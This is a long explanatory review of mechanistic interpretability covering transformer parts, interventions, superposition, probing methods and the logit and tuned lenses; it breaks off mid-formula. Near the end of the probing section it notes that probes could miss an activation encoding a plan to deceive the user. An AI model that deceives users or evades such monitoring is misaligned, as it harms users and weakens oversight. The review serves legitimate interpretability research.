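# Labelling the Parts of a Large Language Model and Reading Its Intermediate States in Plain Language

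## The parts of a transformer and what it means to label and read them

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and scores every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Almost all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that repeat the same few kinds of arithmetic with different numbers. Engineers choose the layout of the stack and the training procedure, and training sets the billions of numbers. The engineers can therefore list every operation the model performs, but they cannot say what purpose most of these operations serve.

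In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set the field the demanding goal of understanding a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical end such as controlling it. Two of the field's central tasks are to say what each part of a model does and to turn the numbers a model holds at some point in its computation into something a person can read.

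### One token's path

Suppose a model receives the prompt "The fourth Gospel was written by". It splits the text into tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token in a table called the embedding, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token. The vector for "by" is the same in every sentence and contains no information about Gospels. The model then keeps one running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the length of this vector as hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

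Each layer changes the residual stream twice, both times by addition. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, layer ℓ does this:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attn stands for the layer's attention heads and MLP for its multi-layer perceptron block. Models also rescale the vector around these steps (normalisation), which the notation leaves out.

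Attention heads carry information between positions. If the vector at "by" is to lead to the right name, some head has to bring over what the positions of "fourth" and "Gospel" hold. A head does this by multiplying the stream at each position with three learned matrices, which give a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position t puts on an earlier position s is

$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

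where d_head is the length of the query, often 64 or 128. The softmax makes the weights positive and has them sum to one. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at t. Queries and keys settle where a head copies from, while values and the output matrix settle what it copies, and Elhage and colleagues showed that one can study the two separately. They also showed that the heads of a layer work independently of one another, each adding its own vector.

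The MLP block works on each position separately, computing $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where σ is a simple nonlinear function such as "set negative numbers to zero". Its hidden units are the neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies σ, and multiplies a fixed vector by the resulting number. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because the context changes only how much of this vector the neuron adds. In many recent models, which use gated variants, the number can also be negative, so the neuron subtracts its vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron that fits the Gospel prompt. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" when the model retrieves the name of the fourth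 Gospel's author.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives every token a score, its logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "John" gets the highest probability if the normalised vector at "by" has a larger dot product with John's row than with any other row.

### The residual stream as a sum

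Because every part only adds, the final vector at a position is the embedding plus everything that the heads and MLP blocks wrote there. For a model with L layers:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

The attention terms split further into one vector per head, and the MLP terms into one vector per neuron plus a constant. For a fixed input, the final normalisation does little more than divide by a number, so the score of "John" splits the same way, with a separate contribution from each head and each neuron.

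Because the stream is a running sum, it may also be possible to decode it at a middle layer. The stream at layer 15 is a partial sum of the vector that the unembedding will receive at the end. It has the same number of entries, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Even with no layers at all, multiplying the embedding by the unembedding gives a crude but usable predictor of which token tends to follow another ("Obama" after "Barack"). A researcher can therefore apply the unembedding at an earlier layer and see which tokens score highest, a method known as the logit lens.

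Early decoding is not guaranteed to work. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free to carry information between layers that the unembedding would never show. They also saw hints that some neurons and heads erase what earlier layers wrote. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* raises a more basic objection, that the terms of the sum depend on each other nonlinearly. Adding a vector v at layer 15 changes the final stream by v plus any resulting changes in the later layers' outputs. The note also argues that, by the same reasoning, a network with no residual connections is "linear" in its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the others. It concludes that methods such as the logit lens must be justified by their results, not by the architecture. That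 seems right. The sum makes early decoding reasonable to try, but it doesn't establish how much the method will reveal at any given layer.

### Role labels and readouts

A role label describes in words what a component does across inputs. A component is any part one can single out, such as a layer, a head, an MLP block, or a neuron. Sharkey and colleagues describe finding a label as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. They contrast this with starting from a concept and searching the network for a part that matches it. A full label covers both what makes the component active and what it then contributes, which can look quite different. For example, neuron 2760 also adds "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, but an automated description of when the neuron activates,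 the kind much earlier work relied on, does not mention John.

A readout, by contrast, describes one activation on one input. An activation here is the list of numbers that a part of the model produces for one token, and a readout can be a class, a list of words or a text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), for example, a prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model counted, a decoding method applied to its middle layers produced the words "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

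The John neuron shows why readouts can't be derived from labels, or labels from readouts. From the label "adds John", a reader knows something about the neuron on every prompt, but not whether the model is currently dealing with an evangelist or a password cracker, or what else the residual stream holds. Even with a complete set of labels, the reader would still have to work out how thousands of contributions combine on a given input. If a readout of the stream just above layer 28 ranks "John" first, the reader learns that the state favours "John" on this prompt. The name could have come from neuron 2760, another neuron, or a head that copied it from earlier in the text, and a perfect set of readouts would still not show what each of these parts does.

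### Present, used, computed

With both products, it is easy to infer a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Suppose a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations, can classify the subject of a sentence as singular or plural from the activations at layer 10. This shows that the information is present at layer 10, but later layers may not use it. An earlier layer may also have computed it, with the residual stream carrying the result to layer 10.

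Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find the same confusions in the history of neuroscience. For example, experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad stretches of the human visual system, but signals from only some of those regions predict how the person will categorise it. Researchers can tell the claims apart by changing something inside the model and measuring what happens to the output. They mostly use three such interventions.

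Ablation removes a component or a direction. Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. They ablate a direction $v$ of length one by subtracting the part of the activation $h$ that lies along it, which leaves $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$. If the behaviour being studied persists, the model can produce it without the part that was removed.

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another. Run the model on "The fourth Gospel was written by" and on "The third Gospel was written by", then copy one head's output from the second run into the first. If the prediction swings from John to Luke, that output carries the difference between the prompts. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the effect of a set of components S on input x is

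$$s(S,x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

where f is the model, $\tilde h_S$ the activations that replace the originals, and M a measure of the output, here the score of "John" minus the score of "Luke".

In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to an activation, $h + \alpha v$, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. If it does, this shows that the rest of the model responds to the direction, but not that the model relies on it without steering or that the concept is represented nowhere else. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can increase or decrease refusal with a single direction, although the model may well encode refusal in several places.

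Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran these tests on a task where the right answers are known. They trained very small transformers, two layers with one head each, on strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, a model must match the most recent one still open. Three quantities were readable inside the trained models: how many brackets are open (depth), how far apart two brackets sit in the nesting (distance), and which open bracket must be closed next. Removing the directions that encode depth had next to no effect on accuracy. In the harder versions of the task, cutting the single attention link from a closing bracket to its correct partner lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967, almost all of it, while cutting a random link lowered it by 0.014. Patching located the matching step in the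 second layer's attention, since feeding correct activations into a corrupted run restored performance fully just after that attention but not at all before it.

So depth and the partner's identity were both present, but only the identity was needed, and the second layer's head did the retrieving. However, further interventions on the queries and keys indicated that the depth and distance directions do help steer that head's attention, so "not needed" is safer to say than "not used". The models are also tiny, and the task depends on finding one matching token, which makes a clean result more likely. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) has since reported a similar split in actual language models, where the attention heads that best encode temporal horizon barely overlap with the heads that causally use it.

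Interventions can also mislead. When researchers ablate an attention head, later components can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input, so a small effect may hide a large role. Large effects can be misleading too. Hu and colleagues recall that suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain stops the bird singing at once, because it disturbs circuits further along, while permanent damage to the region causes only a passing deficit. An effect of any size shows that a component matters, but not what it does. The label for the head in the bracket models is justified because it implies a detailed prediction about which one link matters, and the experiment confirmed that prediction. A claim that "this component computes X" should have at least roughly this much support.

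### Features, superposition and the choice of unit

Researchers have to decide what counts as a part before they can label it, and the obvious choices may be wrong. Single neurons are a reasonable choice in the middle of an MLP block, because the function σ acts on each of them separately. The residual stream has no such natural axes. If one rotated the whole space, and rotated the matrices that read and write it to match, the model would behave identically. The 300th number in the stream therefore has no meaning of its own, and any units the stream contains are directions in the space.

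The term "feature" usually means a direction in activation space that is taken to represent one concept. On this view, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, and projecting $h$ onto $\phi_i$ gives a rough measure of how strongly concept $i$ is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation for some concepts but cite a growing list of exceptions, including concepts that occupy curved or multi-dimensional regions. They also warn that some of a network's reusable units of information may have no natural description in human words, in which case no method could produce a label that fits.

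In a space of d dimensions, only d directions can be fully independent. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more than d features by letting their directions overlap, which they called superposition. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but stored more when each was rarely active.

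Five features can share a plane if their directions are 72 degrees apart. Each feature is read by projecting onto its direction, subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero. When one feature is on at strength 1, the projections onto its two neighbours are 0.31 and those onto the other two are −0.81, so after the subtraction only the true feature remains, at 0.69. When two features that are not neighbours are on, both at strength 1, the one between them receives 0.31 from each and reads 0.31 although it is off, while the two real ones partly cancel each other and read zero. The scheme therefore works well only if features are seldom on together.

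If large models work this way, a single neuron takes part in many unrelated features and no short label will fit it. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Because these neurons seemed common, much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned set. Sharkey and colleagues (2025) judged that none of the architectural parts was a natural unit, because neurons and heads respond to several kinds of thing and some representations seem to spread over several layers. Since then the case against neurons has weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled,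 and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons can be described concisely. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that the field misread its classic examples of mixed neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replies that the largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons per token than the smallest, but about twenty times as many neurons.

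The choice of unit limits what a label can describe. A label for layer 28 as a whole could report at best that it helps with many kinds of recall. The neuron can be labelled "adds John". A head is naturally labelled with a copying rule, such as "copies whatever followed this token last time". A learned feature might be labelled "refusal" and may not correspond to any single neuron or head. Hu and colleagues advise treating the unit as a hypothesis and checking it against the levels above and below. They note that two autoencoders trained separately on the same model can produce different individual features while the larger subspaces those features occupy match.

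### Standards of success

A label or readout can be fluent and still be wrong, so it needs tests that do not depend on how convincing it sounds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, argues that an explanation must be faithful, legible and broad, and that any two of these are insufficient. For example, a faithful account of a circuit may be too large for anyone to follow, and a neat set of features may have nothing to do with the behaviour. Barez and colleagues give a more detailed list of five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. These lists suggest four standards that matter for both labels and readouts.

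Coverage is the share of a model's components, layers or activation content that a method can label or read. Reporting it helps prevent researchers from showing only their best cases, which Barez and colleagues describe as a habit in the field. They define coverage more narrowly, as the fraction of inputs on which a set of components has an effect above some threshold τ. They also give a measure that suits readouts better, the fraction of an activation's variance that a reconstruction fails to explain.

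Faithfulness is how closely a label or readout matches what the model computes. If a method assigns importance scores to components, one can check them against measured effects s(S,x). Necessity and sufficiency are stricter tests. Necessity is the fraction of performance lost when the set of components S is removed, and sufficiency is the fraction kept when everything except S is removed. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit (a set of components and the connections between them) is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. A low necessity score is ambiguous because other components can compensate after an ablation.

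Specificity measures whether a component matters for the behaviour in its label and for little else. It is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If ablating a neuron changes the target by 0.6 and three controls by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, its specificity is 0.6. The score depends heavily on the choice of controls. Unrelated controls make it misleadingly high, and a long enough list of slightly affected controls makes it low.

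The last standard is prediction on new inputs, and it comes closest to what people want an explanation for. Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as how much it raises a person's chance of correctly predicting the model's behaviour on held-out cases, compared with having no explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same principle to the explanations that models give of their own answers. The comparison is needed because a reader can often guess much of the behaviour from the prompt alone. Role labels need testing both on when the part is active and on how it affects the output. A description that perfectly predicts when neuron 2760 will be active, but never mentions John, would not tell a reader how the output changes when someone switches the neuron off. Tests with human readers are slow and expensive, and their results depend on who the readers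 are, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a doctor or a lawyer.

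## Probes that test for one named property

The simplest readout is the output of a probe, which tests for a single property that the researcher chose in advance. Barez and colleagues say probing was most popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to compile a long list of what activations contain. It is still common because it takes little compute, and the disputes over how to interpret its results apply to most other readouts too.

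### Fitting a probe at every layer

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

where h is the activation, w a list of weights of the same length, and b a constant. The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as a probability. In geometric terms, w is a direction and the probe measures how far h extends along it. If the property has many possible values, as a word's part of speech does, a matrix A replaces w and the probe becomes softmax(Ah + b).

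To fit the probe, researchers run the model over labelled texts without changing its weights and save the activations at one layer. They adjust w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), usually with a penalty on large values of w. Finally, they score the probe on examples they did not use to fit it.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether patching would succeed, meaning that copying a state from a run with step-by-step reasoning into a run that answers at once would make the second run's answer correct. States from the same chain of reasoning resemble each other, so the researchers split the data by question into five parts and scored each part with a probe trained on the other four. On average, only 17% of the patches worked in LLaMA 3.1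 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B, so always predicting failure would be 83% accurate on LLaMA. The researchers therefore reported the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing.

Once fitted, a probe takes very little compute to run. The detector in *Grounding Probes* (2026) checks an answer for hallucinations using the activations of a second model that processes the answer. It reduces to one dot product and takes under half a millisecond.

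Researchers often fit one probe per layer and plot accuracy against depth. The curve shows where a linear classifier can read the property. A rise between layers 5 and 10 suggests that the layers in between made the property easier to read, although the information may have been there earlier in a less accessible form. A plateau is weak evidence about what the layers along it do, since the residual stream carries information forward whether or not they do anything with it. Researchers also need a baseline to compare the curve with, because the token alone is often enough to predict the property.

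The best-known result of this kind comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. BERT is an early transformer from Google that fills in missing words. Tenney and colleagues let probes read a weighted mixture of layers, and also added the layers one at a time, recording how much each improved the score:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

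Here P^(ℓ) is a probe with access to every layer up to ℓ. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The idea that layers follow a linguistic order comes from this result, but the order holds only on average. In a sentence where someone "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a place, and relabelled it an organisation (the team) only after they had identified its semantic role. Tenney and colleagues also warned that finding a pattern does not show how the model uses it, so the curves alone cannot establish that layers work in stages.

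### Information in the activation or work by the probe

A probe is a trained model, so a high score may reflect what it learned during its own training. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a control task for part-of-speech tagging by randomly giving every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags. "Dog" might always count as a preposition and "of" as a plural noun. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

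A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from before BERT, reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was 0.1 points more accurate on real tags, but it could have got most of its score by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points.

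Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell which word is present, which helps with tagging.

However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind selectivity that a high control score comes only from the probe's memory. The random tags depend on the word's identity, which activations contain, so the activations can also contribute to the score. Low selectivity therefore does not prove that the probe's accuracy on the property comes from its own learning rather than from the activations.

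Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of effort. Imagine that two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. She sends a first small block with no help from a probe, at log₂K bits per label for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

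$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{m=2}^{M} \sum_{j \in B_m} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_m(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

where M is the number of blocks, n₁ the number of labels in the first one, B_m the set of examples in block m, and y_j and h_j the label and activation of example j. The probability q_m comes from the probe trained on all the blocks before block m. With 45 tags, an uncompressed label costs 5.5 bits. If the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9, the label costs 0.15 bits. A property that the activations represent in a simple way becomes predictable after a few examples, so the message is short.

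For the first layer of ELMo, a large non-linear probe was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The message lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave 85 and 470 kilobits. Voita and Titov also found that message length changed little with the size of the probe, whereas selectivity depends on it heavily. Which layer represents parts of speech best can depend on which of these two measures is used. The real tags took 96 kilobits from the first layer and 115 from the second, so the first layer is better by message length, but it scores lower on selectivity.

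### What a powerful enough map can find

Models may store some properties non-linearly, which is a reason to use non-linear probes. However, a probe with several layers can compute the property itself. If an activation preserves the whole input, a large enough probe with enough data could learn to extract anything computable from the input, whatever the model does with that input.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a stronger version of this for causal abstraction, a method based on interventions. Many researchers had hoped this method would avoid the problems of probing. The researcher proposes an algorithm the network might follow and looks for an invertible map φ that turns activations into coordinates matching the algorithm's variables. To test the map, the researcher applies φ to activations from two inputs, swaps the coordinates that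 represent one variable, applies φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network. The swap counts as a success if the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

The theorem applies to networks that solve the task, lose no information about the input at any layer, and can produce every output from every layer. If two further technical conditions hold, then for any algorithm that solves the task, some φ makes such a network match that algorithm perfectly. In effect, φ can compute the input from the activation, run the algorithm itself, and write back an activation that leads to the required output.

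Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had one inner variable, the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear φ of eight layers, Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm on essentially every swap, although they could not do the task. With a linear φ, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match. The theorem does not guarantee that φ can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs, but Sutter and colleagues scored it on held-out examples.

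High accuracy from a non-linear probe is weak evidence about the model unless the same probe does much worse on a randomly initialised copy or on control labels. Adding an intervention doesn't solve this problem if the map that directs the intervention is just as flexible as the probe. Using only linear probes helps, but it assumes that models store information linearly, and a linear probe will miss information stored in other ways.

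A probe's failure is also inconclusive, even if the probe is non-linear. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf of function vectors, which make a model perform a task it would otherwise infer from examples in the prompt. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vectors steered the output even though a two-layer probe and two kinds of lens all failed to decode the answer.

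### Erasing the property

Selectivity and description length concern what the probe can extract, and neither measures whether the model uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by deleting the property and observing what the model could no longer do. One probe is not enough for this, because a second probe can often find the same property along other directions. They therefore fitted a linear classifier with weights W₁, removed everything it could read, fitted another on what remained, and repeated this until no classifier beat always guessing the commonest label. Each step applies the projection

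$$P_i = I - W_i^{+} W_i, \qquad h \leftarrow P_i h$$

where I is the identity matrix and W⁺ the pseudo-inverse, so that W_iP_ih = 0. For a single direction this is the ablation formula h − (v · h)v. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly when the words were visible in its input. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information lowered this to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, but deleting that information left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%. Across six properties, a small sample, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion lowered word prediction accuracy.

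These experiments can go wrong by removing too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of them and found that in two, random deletions did more damage than targeted ones. For fine-grained parts of speech, the original method used 765 projections and reduced word-prediction accuracy to 14.6%, but 765 random projections reduced it to 4.9%. A simpler method removes one direction per class, the difference between the average activation of that class and the average of the rest. Its 45 projections reduced accuracy to 65.4%, while 45 random ones left it at 93.9%. BERT seems to use parts of speech, but the drop in accuracy from removing them is closer to 29 points than to the 82 in the original experiment.

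Deletions can also remove too little. Many studies delete only the probe's own direction, and *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this fails. Suppose a model stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second copy. In every case Jiang checked, a refitted probe recovered the original accuracy. When Jiang deleted directions until no linear probe worked, two small pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, compared with under 3% for random deletions of the same size. So a near-zero effect, like the one Sharma and colleagues reported for bracket depth, is convincing only if a refitted probe also fails after the deletion.

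The layer where a probe is most accurate is a poor guide to where a property matters. In every pretrained model that Jiang studied, that layer was several layers above the one where deleting the property did the most damage. Elazar and colleagues had found a related mismatch in BERT. When the words were visible, deleting part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, although Tenney and colleagues had placed that information in the early layers.

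### Whether hidden states know more than the model says

Many recent studies test whether a probe can detect a wrong answer when the model's output gives no sign of the error. Some results are encouraging. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), linear models fitted to a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the text answers of language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

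Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported something similar for multiple-choice questions. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged the differences to get a direction. They scored new answers by the dot product of their activations with this direction, which worked about as well as a trained linear probe. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this raised accuracy from 41% to 61% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and from 44% to 67% for Gemma-2-2B, compared with choosing the answer whose text had the highest probability under the model. Across the five models tested, the method worked best about 65 to 70% of the way through the layers. However, the search started at 60%, and the smallest Llama model did best at that first setting, so earlier layers might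 work better.

The largest gains, of 38 to 52 points, came on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid confidently wrong answers. The comparison method, choosing the most probable text, was easy to beat there because its accuracy was only 29 to 40%. The direction did not help with answers that a model wrote itself. Using the direction to choose among five generated answers to each TriviaQA trivia question gave 35.3% accuracy, against 36.0% for the answer the model gives without random sampling.

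Probes look less useful in studies that control for information already available from the prompt or the output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to output-side information raised AUROC by 0.0016 to 0.0596. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes for correctness beat predictions from features of the prompt by at most about 3 points. That paper suggests this is because a model must represent its decision to refuse or to make something up, but need not represent whether its answer matches the world.

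Hidden knowledge seems to exist in narrower settings. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to track, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. But in ordinary text generation, ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat the probes.

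A probe's name can also overstate what the probe detects. Armstrong and colleagues found that the "correctness" directions for different tests were mostly close to perpendicular, and that using the direction from ARC, a test of science questions, to choose sentence endings lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points. A researcher who had tested only ARC might have called its direction a truth direction.

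Probes can test any layer for a property using little compute, provided someone already has labelled examples of that property. With good controls, that can be enough to monitor a known property. But even many accurate probes for grammar and geography would not reveal that the same activation also encodes a plan to deceive the user, if nobody had thought to label plans. Verbalisers, which work like probes that accept any question in ordinary language, reduce the need for new labelled examples, but someone still has to think of what to ask.

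## Decoding intermediate layers into words with the logit lens and its trained variants

Unlike a probe, a lens needs no labelled examples, because it uses the model's vocabulary instead. It turns an intermediate activation into a score for every token, so "London" can get the highest score even if nobody was looking for cities. However, the readout is limited to single tokens. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. A reader who sees only "photo" among the top tokens can't tell which word it belongs to.

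### The logit lens

If u_k stands for the sum of what layer k's attention heads and MLP block write to the residual stream, the model's output scores are

$$\mathrm{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k\Big)$$

where W_U is the unembedding and norm the final normalisation. The logit lens sets all the later updates to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

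The logit lens reproduces the model's output exactly when applied after the last layer, because there are no remaining layers to skip. At earlier layers, it gives the scores the model would produce if every remaining layer added nothing.

In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied the logit lens to a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The input was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The first layers often gave nonsense, or words that had only the right part of speech. Sensible guesses appeared after that, and by the middle layers the model's final choice was usually among the top candidates. After "GPT-3, an", some intermediate layers gave "enormous" or "massive". After "aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" and finally "oregressive". After "175", it gave "million" and then a comma, which was the model's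 final prediction, although the text continues with "billion".

nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to resemble the input token and the late layers to resemble the output. Instead, the input token lost its lead after a single layer. An addendum to the post softened this finding, since the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is high for a vocabulary of this size.

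Another test used a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The attention heads may have copied "plasma" to this position only at the end, or the word may have arrived earlier in a form that the unembedding does not pick up. The lens alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so a word's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the state lacks it.

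### When later layers swap the coordinates

nostalgebraist also noted that a model could rotate its vectors between layers and still compute the same output, in which case the lens would fail. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Residual connections make it easy to leave a vector in the same coordinates, and the penalty on large weights during training favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are tendencies, and a model that departs from them can make the lens confidently wrong.

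Take a residual stream with two entries and a vocabulary of two words, and ignore normalisation. The unembedding row for "cat" is (1, 0) and the row for "dog" is (0, 1), so the first entry of the final state is the score of "cat" and the second is the score of "dog". Halfway through the model the state is (3, 1). The later layers together add (h₂ − h₁, h₁ − h₂), which swaps the two entries:

$$(3,\,1) + (-2,\,2) = (1,\,3)$$

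The model therefore outputs "dog", with probability e³/(e³ + e) = 0.88. The logit lens, applied halfway through the model, gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. On every input, the word the lens ranks first is the one the model ranks last, and the readout contains no sign of this error.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens fails in several models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token.

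They also measured bias by averaging the lens's probabilities over many texts and comparing them with the model's averages:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

Here p(v) is the average probability that the model gives to token v, and q_ℓ(v) is the average that the lens gives it at layer ℓ. The result is zero if the two averages are equal for every token. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the outputs of the smallest Pythia model that Belrose and colleagues used differ from those of the largest by 0.0068 bits on this measure. A token can therefore rank high at a middle layer because the lens gives it too much probability on all inputs. Belrose and colleagues add that a rational agent's beliefs should not drift in a predictable direction, so one should not interpret a biased sequence of readouts as a model updating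 its beliefs.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to insert a trained map before the unembedding:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own square matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ. In the two-word example, a matrix that swaps the entries corrects the lens completely. If the later layers instead always added (0, 3), the state (3, 1) would end as (3, 4), and b = (0, 3) would be enough. Real layers also make changes that depend on the input in complicated ways, and no fixed map of this kind can reproduce them all.

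To train the map, Belrose and colleagues froze the model and minimised

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q_\ell)\big]$$

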